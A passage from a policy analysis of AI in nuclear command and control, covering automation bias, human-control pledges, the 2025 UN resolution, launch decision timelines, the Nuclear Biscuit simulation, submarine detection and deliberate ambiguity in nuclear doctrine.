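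US officials seem comfortable with this. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Admiral Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told a House subcommittee in a written statement in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Correll said they helped to analyse and interpret large streams of data, but he did not describe the tasks in enough detail to show how close they come to a nuclear decision. Two months later the administration repeated its pledge on "informing", so it presumably saw no conflict between the pledge and these uses. However, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI for nuclear operations was a lower priority at the Pentagon than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

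The pledges are firmest on launches that no person has authorised, where leaders have the least temptation to cheat. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to other people or machines. By its account, only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission can authorise a launch, and he has little reason to share that authority with a computer. This is probably right about leaders who expect to survive, but a leader who fears a decapitation strike has more reason to automate. North Korea, whose law provides for an "automatic" strike, is not among the seven states.

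### When a person approves a machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

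People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was supposed to be also mattered.

A short introductory course could make officers trust software more than they should. The experiment doesn't prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI but did not assign it at random. The participants were also members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with nothing at stake. Missile-warning crews practise constantly and might do better, though they would be under much more pressure.

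Real crews made mistakes of this kind during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board, after its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery could reach its headquarters only indirectly.

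On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers to be ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew thought they were in the loop, but the system did not need their approval to fire, and they could only intervene to stop it.

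The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. With that many flights in range, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

The F/A-18 case is good evidence that an operator can misunderstand what a machine is about to do. The Tornado case is weaker evidence of automation bias. The Patriot crew believed a wrong classification, but they had little time and almost nothing to check it against, so they might have made the same mistake with a human adviser.

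On 28 February 2026, a mistaken strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. US forces did use AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, but this does not establish that AI selected the school or that an officer approved the strike because of a machine's recommendation. The strike is therefore not yet evidence of automation bias.

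A president might also rely on AI without knowing it. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries more about systems next to nuclear command than those inside it. Suppose an analyst in an ordinary intelligence office uses a language model to summarise reports on troop movements. Another office copies the summary into a wider assessment, and that assessment reaches the people preparing nuclear options. People handle the information at every step, but the president has no reason to ask whether the model invented something.

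Decisions made with AI should be compared with how presidents would decide without it, which is not very reassuring either. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to choose can hardly weigh the options properly today. Software that estimated the military effects and civilian deaths of each option might help the president choose more carefully. This is a reasonable argument for using AI as a source of information, as long as the president can find out when that information is wrong.

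### Reducing automation bias

Several experiments suggest that training and better design help, though less than one might hope. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied people doing simulated flight tasks in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Participants who learned about automation bias beforehand followed wrong advice less often, but they were no better at noticing problems that the computer had failed to report.

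The same experiment compared pairs of people with individuals, and the pairs were just as likely to make both kinds of mistake. This suggests that the two-person rule won't solve the problem. Two officers can stop each other from doing something unauthorised, but if they both look at the same wrong display, they may both believe it.

In another study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What officers are held accountable for probably matters, because an officer who expects to be punished only for missing an attack has a reason to believe every alarm.

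Designers can also change what a system shows the people using it. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots fly a simulator with a computer that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the computer was overall, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to change course when their first response wasn't working.

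This would be harder to achieve in nuclear warning. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the launches that software reports with 90 per cent confidence are real. Checking that figure to within five percentage points takes about 140 such reports. Space launches and missile tests could help supply them, but they would calibrate only the software's confidence that someone has launched a rocket. No one can calibrate its confidence that a nuclear attack has begun, because there are no past cases.

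Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested designs that do this, such as asking participants to make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. Displaying the evidence against a warning might have a similar effect, but no public experiment seems to have tested this with nuclear crews.

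Making people more suspicious of software can increase the total number of errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 assessments in exercises and gets 100 of them wrong. An officer who catches half of these errors removes 50, but if he also rejects 1 per cent of the correct assessments, he adds 99, and the total rises from 100 to 149.

The officer could still be well worth having, because some errors are worse than others. Accepting a false report of an attack could start a nuclear war. If the officer rejected a true one, the United States might only lose the chance to fire before the missiles land, and its submarines could still retaliate. If accepting a false report is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, and all 100 of the software's errors are false reports of attack, the 50 errors he catches outweigh his 99 mistakes about five to one. But a country with few weapons that could survive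 an attack might weigh the two errors more evenly.

### Conditions that an auditor could check

"Meaningful human control" is hard to define, but some of what makes control meaningful leaves a trace. An auditor with access to a command post could check at least four conditions:

- **Time.** Records from exercises show how long officers had between receiving the software's assessment and having to act on it, and whether they could finish their checks. (How to create more time in a crisis is a separate problem.)
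- **Independent information.** Officers can see satellite and radar reports that have not passed through the software. An auditor can test this by making the software give a false result and seeing whether the other screens still contradict it.
- **Authority to refuse.** Written procedures let an officer reject the software's output, and the process waits when he does.
- **No penalty for refusing.** Officers who honestly rejected an assessment in an exercise have the same chance of promotion as their colleagues, even if they were wrong.

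The crew that fired on the Tornado would have failed on the first two. They had a minute to decide, and their usual ways of checking the target were broken or missing. They did have the formal authority to hold their fire.

The penalty is easy to overlook because it may come much later, or for something short of refusal. Petrov received a reprimand after his false alarm. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to serve on a US missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him. Other officers could have concluded that asking such questions would put their careers at risk.

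Letting an officer reject a computer's assessment is much less controversial than letting him refuse a president's order. Rejecting the assessment does little harm if he has better information, but allowing him to refuse an authenticated order weakens the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, because an enemy might hope that enough officers would refuse. Governments can therefore accept all four conditions for warning and advice without deciding how much discretion launch crews should have.

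Exercises could show whether the conditions work. Examiners would plant some false assessments among true ones and count how often officers rejected each kind, because a test with only false assessments would reward a crew that rejected everything. Even a crew that caught all 20 planted errors could miss up to about 14 per cent of such errors, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and real errors might be harder to spot than the planted ones.

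The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes testing software together with its operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both. This would reveal much more than testing the software alone, because automation bias depends on both the software and the operator.

Shanahan concentrates on where information comes from. He would at least require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants experts to look for ways errors could spread between systems. Disclosure is a useful addition to the four conditions, because officers can't look for independent information if they don't know what it needs to be independent of. Neither he nor the Federation's memo proposes protecting people who refuse.

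Su and colleagues look for lessons in the long debate about autonomous conventional weapons. A 2024 United Nations report lists abilities that states think human operators need, including enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and the power to change its mission and to switch it off. These abilities overlap with having independent information and the authority to refuse. The SIPRI report also suggests shutdown mechanisms and tougher standards for riskier uses of AI, like those in the European Union's AI Act.

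Shutting software down is a safeguard only if people can manage without it. A command that has replaced its analysts with a program might be less safe if it switches the program off in a crisis, so exercises should include working without it.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would go further than the national pledges. He wants "firebreaks" that physically separate warning algorithms from launch authority, and he opposes AI-assisted software for choosing the targets in nuclear war plans or adapting them during a war. His approach would forbid some machine-ranked options even if a person approved them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for cooperative security agreements to turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

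Kimball's ban would remove the temptation to approve a machine's choices too easily, but it would also rule out software that might warn a president about civilian deaths or an overlooked risk. A narrower rule might let software estimate the consequences of options that people had drafted, but not rank the options. The software would still have some influence, since an option with a lower estimate of deaths would look better.

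### The United Nations vote and the 2026 conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

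The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI will "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they carry out those policies, without compromising national security.

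Governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it, and they have said little publicly about why. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text earlier that autumn by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The committee also voted on a broader resolution about military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed that one because it might lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology. The same objection may explain the US vote on nuclear command, but the quoted statement concerned the broader resolution.

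Russia complained in December 2024 that phrases such as "meaningful human control" have no clear definition in international law. Japan, which relies on US nuclear protection, abstained in the UN committee vote. It cited the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

The resolution's wording suggests other reasons for voting against it. Britain and France had promised human control over actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution covers entire command systems and asks governments to explain their safeguards. It also begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear-armed states often oppose resolutions that press them to disarm. A vote against it is therefore not good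 evidence that a government plans to let AI launch its missiles.

Some states without nuclear weapons also have doubts about the principle. Su and colleagues report that officials from these states worried in private that promising human control would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States had wanted a sentence on human control in its 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, but these objections led to its removal.

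The 2026 NPT review conference produced new national statements but no joint commitment. It ended in May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. Kimball says that the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of passages committing them to disarmament negotiations, and that the final draft only called on them to hold constructive dialogue.

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Kimball urged them in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement was about AI in general, and it is unclear whether nuclear command is on the agenda.

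### Verifying a promise about people

Countries can count each other's missile silos from space, but a satellite cannot show whether an officer questioned an assessment before approving it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo acknowledges that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Letting foreign inspectors into a command post could show them how to disable it, which would make a decapitation strike more tempting.

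Software is also hard to verify because its owner can change it after the inspectors leave. The Patriot could operate in more than one mode, so watching a crew approve each shot one day would not have shown how the battery would operate the next. Inspectors could more easily confirm that no cable connects a warning computer to the launch system, but that would verify only part of a pledge like the American one. A computer with no connection to the missiles can still advise a president, and governments have stronger reasons to use AI for advice than for any other part of the process.

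Verifying a promise to keep a human in the loop matters less if a state would gain nothing by breaking it. A government that automated retaliation to frighten its enemies would have to reveal the system. A government with other motives could keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. A government might also quietly give software more of the work of warning and advice because it is faster and cheaper, without deciding to break the promise.

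Domestic auditors could catch that kind of drift. They can have security clearances and visit without warning, and their own government has good reason to want accidents found. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Audits can make a country's command system safer even if rivals don't believe the reports.

Su and colleagues suggest agreements on behaviour, modelled on two from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, and in 1989 they did the same for dangerous military activities. These may be better models than a treaty on software, since each side can see whether the other is complying. If states agreed to keep AI-guided drones away from each other's warning radars, a radar crew could check a drone's distance much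 as a captain in 1972 could check another ship's.

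## Keeping choices open during a crisis

Even when officers and the president are free to reject a computer's assessment, they need time to do it. Flexibility is the range of choices still open to a leader when a crisis comes, including the choice to wait. This can differ from the number of options in a war plan. Suppose a plan has 12 options, ten of which use missiles in silos. Once enemy warheads have destroyed the silos, the president has two options left. A plan with only four options, all using submarines at sea, would still offer four.

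Adding options can also change a decision for no good reason. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey in which the psychologist Paul Slovic, the former STRATCOM strike adviser Daniel Post and three colleagues asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save US troops. When the options included a strike that would kill two million civilians, more people chose one that would kill 100,000, including some who would otherwise have chosen not to strike. Psychologists call this the decoy effect.

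The respondents were ordinary people making a hypothetical choice, and the study was still under peer review in August 2025. But *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises the same concern about military and civilian leaders, and real plans usually list any small nuclear option alongside much larger ones.

### A time budget for a missile attack

Waiting is hardest when missiles may already be in the air. Hays analyzes a hypothetical Russian first strike that follows months of cyberattacks and a collapse of diplomacy in Europe. Officers first hold a conference to assess the warning. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they hold a second conference with the president to choose a response, and a third to send the order.

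Hays gives a warning time of 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines. He doesn't say how long each step between launch and impact takes, so the step times below are rough assumptions. They treat 30 and 15 minutes as the whole time from launch to impact.

| Step | 30-minute attack | 15-minute attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 | 2 |
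| Officers assess the warning | 6 | 6 |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 5 | 5 |
| Staff send the order and crews launch | 5 | 5 |
| Missiles get clear of their silos | 2 | 2 |
| **Left for the president** | **10** | **−5** |

Officials took about six minutes to reject the false warning of 1979. The launch figure comes from Bruce Blair, who served on a US missile crew in the 1970s. He said in The New World's *The brain and the bomb* that a crew needs about one minute for its checklist, and that 400 warheads could be on their way within five minutes. The figures for detection, briefing and getting clear are guesses.

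Ten minutes is close to the usual estimate for a president's decision time. The negative figure means nobody could follow these steps and still launch before a 15-minute attack landed. Officers could save time by calling the president before radar had detected the missiles, but the president would then have to decide on weaker evidence.

If software halved the time for assessment, the president would have 13 minutes instead of ten. If it made detection, assessment and briefing instantaneous, he would have 23 minutes in the longer attack and eight in the shorter one. AI could not give him more time than that without speeding up the launch itself. A president who was willing to wait until after the warheads landed might have hours or days, so a change of policy could give him far more time than software could.

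Better evidence might help more than extra minutes. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make the warning clearer, which would allow longer conferences with more people. But the software would need good data, and some of the newest data may be hard to use. The older US warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but the larger networks now going into orbit may not have. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to the less trusted readings. He also notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. AI could not supply the missing radar confirmation if an attack came from the south.

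No sensor can show whether a foreign leader ordered a missile launch. That question matters less if hundreds of missiles are heading for US silos, since nobody launches hundreds by accident. If there are only one or two, whether the leader ordered the launch could be the most important fact, and a president would have to learn it from people.

### The dispute over launch under attack

The ten-minute deadline exists because the president might want to fire the silo-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them. Silos don't move, and Russia knows where they are. Supporters of launch under attack argue that an enemy who expected the United States to wait might hope to destroy most of these missiles on the ground.

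The possibility of an early launch makes an attack on missile silos less attractive. Suppose an attack would destroy 90 per cent of 400 silo-based missiles, leaving 40. If the attacker thinks there is a one in four chance that the United States will launch before the warheads arrive, it has to expect an average of 130 missiles in return (a quarter of 400 plus three quarters of 40). Much of the deterrent effect therefore comes from the ability to launch early, even if the president would probably not use it. This fits the official US position of keeping the ability without relying on it.

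Opponents reply that the president would risk starting a war by mistake to save a fairly small part of the arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) counts about 1,800 US warheads that could be delivered promptly. If the silos hold 400 of them, losing every silo would remove about 22 per cent of them. A real attack would probably also hit bombers on the ground and submarines in port, but submarines at sea would survive. And, as Hays notes, crews cannot disable a missile after launch, even one fired by mistake.

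Some opponents would remove the cause of the deadline. Global Zero, a campaign for abolishing nuclear weapons, wants to end launch on warning and phase out the land-based missiles. Supporters of the silos answer that without them an enemy would need to hit only a few bases and command centres, whereas today it would have to use perhaps 800 warheads, two for each silo. This is a reason to keep the silos but not to launch from them early, because an enemy would have to use the 800 warheads whether or not the missiles were still in the silos when the warheads arrived.

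A better argument against waiting is that the attack might kill the president or cut the links to the forces. Riding out an attack, which means absorbing it before responding, is therefore safe only if the command system survives too. Otherwise the president still has a deadline, because any order to respond must go out before the president is killed or cut off from the forces.

It is not publicly known how the United States would choose. New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch* repeats the journalist Annie Jacobsen's claim that US policy is to fire as soon as electronic warnings are confirmed. That is too definite. Hays says the plans include elements of firing on warning, firing after the first explosions and riding out the whole attack, and that officials deliberately do not say which comes first. (He uses "launch under attack" for firing after the first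 explosions, and other writers use it for firing before them, which causes a lot of confusion.)

### The Nuclear Biscuit experiment

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, used virtual reality to put people in a president's position. They ran the study from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton SGS's *The Nuclear Biscuit*. The study consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations.

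In a virtual reality simulation of a nuclear crisis, the player hears an alarm, and a military officer takes him to a secure room. A clock counts down from 15 minutes. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a voice from Strategic Command warning that without a decision "we will lose our entire ICBM force", meaning the silo-based missiles. Advisers offer three attack options, the smallest of which would kill 5 to 15 million people. The largest would kill up to 45 million, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

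In the simulation, sirens wail and advisers talk urgently, but they cannot say whether a cyberattack or a technical fault caused the warning. If the player hesitates, a voice demands guidance. The simulation ends when the military aide shows the launch codes, so the player never learns whether the attack was real.

Riles says in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, that about two-thirds of participants chose to launch. Kütt had suggested a higher share in December 2021, when he told the Guardian that "only very few decided not to respond" (reposted in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*), but he may have been describing a different group of players. Riles also mentions seven minutes for the decision, perhaps because the advisers use some of the 15 minutes to present the options.

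Weiner (2024) concludes in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide as rationally as US policy assumes. The choice to launch doesn't establish that by itself, because someone might calmly decide that a country has to retaliate to keep its threats credible. The players' stated reasons are better evidence. Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fell back on familiar phrases and tried to protect the missiles rather than human lives. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive, so other researchers can check this interpretation.

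The scenario also encouraged players to launch. It presented the loss of the missiles as the outcome to prevent, and it listed three attacks as options but not waiting. Global Zero helped to pay for the project, and a supporter of launch under attack would probably have written a different script. Still, a real briefing might have the same slant, because officers whose job is to prepare attacks will naturally offer them.

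Weiner later ran a survey to test the effect of adding the missing option, "don't launch", to the list. More people decided not to launch when the option was listed, and most of them would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths. She wants every real briefing to present "don't launch" as prominently as the attacks. This seems like an easy and sensible change, although a survey cannot show how much it would affect a president whose advisers were urging him to hurry.

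### What a leader needs in order to wait

A president can wait if he expects the country to still have weapons, a way to send orders and someone with authority to give them after an attack. The United States has put a lot of effort into all three. Submarines hide at sea, and aircraft trailing long antennas can send them very low frequency radio signals. These signals travel under water, so the submarines do not have to surface and reveal their position. If the president dies, authority passes to the vice president and then down the legal line of succession. In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, advisers told the Guardian's reporter to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he was killed.

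Waiting also requires information from the places under attack. The US sensors that detect nuclear explosions are mostly on GPS satellites, and Hays warns that their modernisation has lagged behind the rest of the system. He thinks AI could combine data from satellites, radar and intercepted signals to estimate quickly which forces had survived. This could be a better use of AI than speeding up the first decision, because staff would have more time to check the result. But an enemy could feed the software false data, and much of what it relied on might be gone.

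A president can order bombers into the air, where they are harder to destroy, and call them back hours later, but cannot recall a missile after launch. The president can also hold back part of the force and, if the decision can wait, consult more people. NTI's *Risky Business* reports a proposal to require consultation with the cabinet and military advisers whenever a nuclear decision is not urgent.

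The other side may be able to explain what happened. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An attacker could use it to lie, but a leader who receives a call about an accidental launch has a reason to wait and see whether more missiles follow. Routine contact probably makes such a call easier to believe, and Washington and Moscow now have little of it. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026. Six months later a Russian official said the two governments were not in contact on nuclear arms control.

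Advance notice of missile tests can prevent some alarms if it reaches the right people. In 1995, Norway's notice of a research rocket launch did not reach them. On 6 July 2026, China fired a missile from a submarine over the Pacific. It had told countries in the region, but several complained that the notice was too short. The United States and 40 other countries then called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches.

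### Letters of last resort and adaptive planning

Britain and the United States have planned very differently for a broken command system. A British prime minister writes a sealed "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine. The options reportedly include ordering the commander to retaliate, ordering him not to, leaving the decision to his judgement or placing the submarine under an ally's command. The letter is opened only if the commander concludes that the government no longer exists, and the letters are destroyed unread when the prime minister leaves office.

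A British prime minister is under much less pressure to act on a warning, because Britain has no silos to lose and she knows that her letter to its submarine commanders will survive her. She can also use the letter to order them not to retaliate, an option Perimeter did not offer. But she has to write it without knowing who will attack, how many people will die or whether the attack will be a mistake. Each commander also has to decide what silence from London means, as Eisenhower's commanders would have had to with silence from Washington.

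Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters. The US approach depends much more on keeping a president, or a successor, in contact with the forces. Adaptive planning can then take account of facts that nobody could have foreseen when writing a letter, but it needs staff, data, communications and time. General Cotton mentioned two hours for preparing options, which is 12 times the ten minutes in the time budget. Without much faster software, adaptive planning is useful mainly in a slower crisis or after riding out an attack. Faster software could produce a new plan within the ten minutes, but it would not give the president any more reason to believe the warning.

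President Biden's 2024 guidance, which requires this kind of planning, will probably be replaced soon. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate that he did not plan a formal posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. By August he was leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review" with Admiral Correll. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby said this included a "relook at the employment guidance". The Pentagon must give Congress a summary of the changes 60 days in advance, according to Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

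The details of the administration's tactical nuclear plans are still unclear. Two senators wrote to the Pentagon on 24 November to ask for a classified briefing and for answers by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

Officials have described two changes that could affect flexibility in opposite ways. One is to add limited options for regional wars. Correll says a larger number of tactical weapons would make an enemy less willing to use its own. According to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, the 2018 posture review made the same claim about low-yield options. The Arms Control Association expects more options to increase the risk of war, because nobody can be sure that a small nuclear attack will stay small. Nixon's advisers had much the same argument in the 1970s. The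 decoy effect is another reason for caution, since a small strike may look better to a president simply because the book also contains a terrible one.

The other change is to put less emphasis on damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can hit the United States. The Arms Control Association argues that Russian and Chinese leaders have a reason to launch early in a crisis if they expect US missiles to destroy theirs on the ground. Less emphasis on damage limitation could give those leaders more time, which matters because an American president's ability to wait is much less useful if they cannot wait too.

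### Could AI make waiting too dangerous?

A country that relies on hidden nuclear weapons can delay a launch decision in a crisis only while those weapons stay hidden. Johnson (2020) listed the detection of mobile missiles and submarines among the military uses of AI. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the Carnegie analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures and force leaders to respond dangerously fast.

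Some fear that AI will find submarines by picking out a faint signal that people have been missing. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert, says in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have plenty of good sensors but struggle to sort through the data. Machine learning is well suited to this. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans* (2020) that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden from new technologies "may be insuperable".

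More recent work is less pessimistic. Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offers a real improvement, and that the improvement is gradual. None of the technologies meaningfully threatens today's well-hidden submarines in the near term.

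An attacker would also have to find nearly all of the submarines at the same time. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of tracking each one. If the chances are independent, it will track all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. With a 90 per cent chance for each, it will still track all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities. A breakthrough in tracking would probably work against all ten, though, so the chances might not be independent.

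Britain has much less protection from numbers, because it may have only one submarine on patrol. An adversary with a 50 per cent chance of tracking that submarine would have the same chance of finding Britain's entire nuclear force at sea. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* raises this problem for countries that depend largely on submarines. If the submarine were sunk, the letter of last resort on board could not be carried out.

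Mobile missiles on land may be easier to find. *AI and ISR*, a forum post and therefore weak evidence, says that a moderately sized network of radar satellites could plausibly watch most of the areas where they might be, almost continuously. The attacker would still have to hit a launcher after finding it. A launcher that drives at 50 km/h for the 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive could be anywhere within 25 km, an area of about 1,960 square km. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, the attacker would need about 70 warheads to cover that area. The attacker would need fewer if there were few roads, or if the weapon could follow the launcher or arrive sooner. The hardest part would be telling real launchers from decoys and ordinary lorries every time.

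An attacker might also try to disable missiles before launch, for example with a cyberattack, and AI could help it find flaws in their software. In July 2026, a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts convened by the Vatican called for measures to prevent malicious AI attacks on nuclear infrastructure. The feasibility of such attacks is hard to judge because both sides keep their methods and weaknesses secret. But an attacker could not test its method on the real missiles without risking discovery, and the method would have to work on nearly all of them at once. If it failed on ten missiles, the attacker would find out only after they had been launched.

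Defenders can use the same technology to search their own code for flaws, build decoys that confuse image-recognition software, and listen for vessels following their submarines. Stefanick (2025) thinks new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them for long, because geography and the physics of the ocean make them hard to track. The defender also knows where its own submarine is, which makes it much easier to decide where to look for a pursuer. A rich navy can exploit these advantages more easily than a country with a few noisy submarines or a small number of missile trucks.

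Leaders' beliefs about their forces may change sooner than the forces themselves. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that American AI could find their submarines, they might decide to launch on warning even though waiting would have been safe. The United States therefore has some reason to want its opponents to trust that their submarines can stay hidden. But its navy also has reasons to look for those submarines, and it cannot easily prove that it has failed to find them.

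## Deliberate ambiguity about when nuclear weapons would be used

A leader's options in a crisis also depend on what his government has said beforehand. If it has announced exactly when it would use nuclear weapons, he will find it harder to decide otherwise. Britain, France, Russia and the United States therefore leave some of the conditions for using them unstated on purpose, which strategists call deliberate ambiguity. Officials argue that an enemy who does not know where the limit is will stay well short of it, but critics answer that the enemy may guess wrong.

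### What a government can leave unsaid

A government can be vague about its threshold (which acts would lead it to use nuclear weapons), the scale and timing of its response, its capability, or who decides. It can be vague about some of these and open about others. India publishes a threshold and promises a "massive" response, but does not publish the size of its arsenal. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it has no public threshold.

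Vagueness about capability can deter an enemy even if he knows exactly what would provoke retaliation, because he cannot be sure a first strike would destroy enough weapons to prevent it. The case for vagueness about who decides is weaker. It might discourage an attack on the leadership, since the attacker would not know whose death would prevent retaliation. But a foreign leader trying to explain an accident would not know whom to call, and could not tell whether a general's threat was official.

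### Why a vague threshold might deter

Suppose an opponent can push a dispute through 100 steps, from a border incident to a full invasion, and gains one point with each step. The defending government would use nuclear weapons at step 60. If it announces this, the opponent can safely go to step 59.

If the government says nothing, the opponent has to guess where the line is. Suppose it thinks the line is equally likely to be at any step from 41 to 80, and that it would lose 1,000 points if the government retaliated. Going from step 40 to step 41 then gains it one point but carries a 1 in 40 chance of retaliation, an average loss of 25 points, so it stops at step 40. By staying silent, the government has deterred 19 further steps that it would never have used nuclear weapons to prevent.

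The same silence fails against an opponent who guesses too high. If the line is at step 60 but he thinks it is somewhere between steps 71 and 90, he will head for step 70 and start a nuclear war at step 60 while believing he is safe. An announced line would have stopped him at step 59. Whether ambiguity helps therefore depends on the opponent's guess, which the defending government can do little to control.

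Announcing a line also puts pressure on the leader to enforce it. In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". A year later, after a sarin attack near Damascus, he asked Congress to approve a military strike, then accepted a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead. Critics still say that he damaged American credibility, but he was able to avoid the strike, and the case involved no nuclear threat. A president who had drawn a nuclear line would face a much worse choice if an enemy crossed it only slightly.

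### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The main difficulty with nuclear threats is that carrying one out against another nuclear power could be suicidal, and vagueness does not change that. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that a leader who cannot believably threaten to start a nuclear war can still do something that might cause one. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

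His analogy was two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, or dance on loose gravel, until the other is frightened enough to give in.

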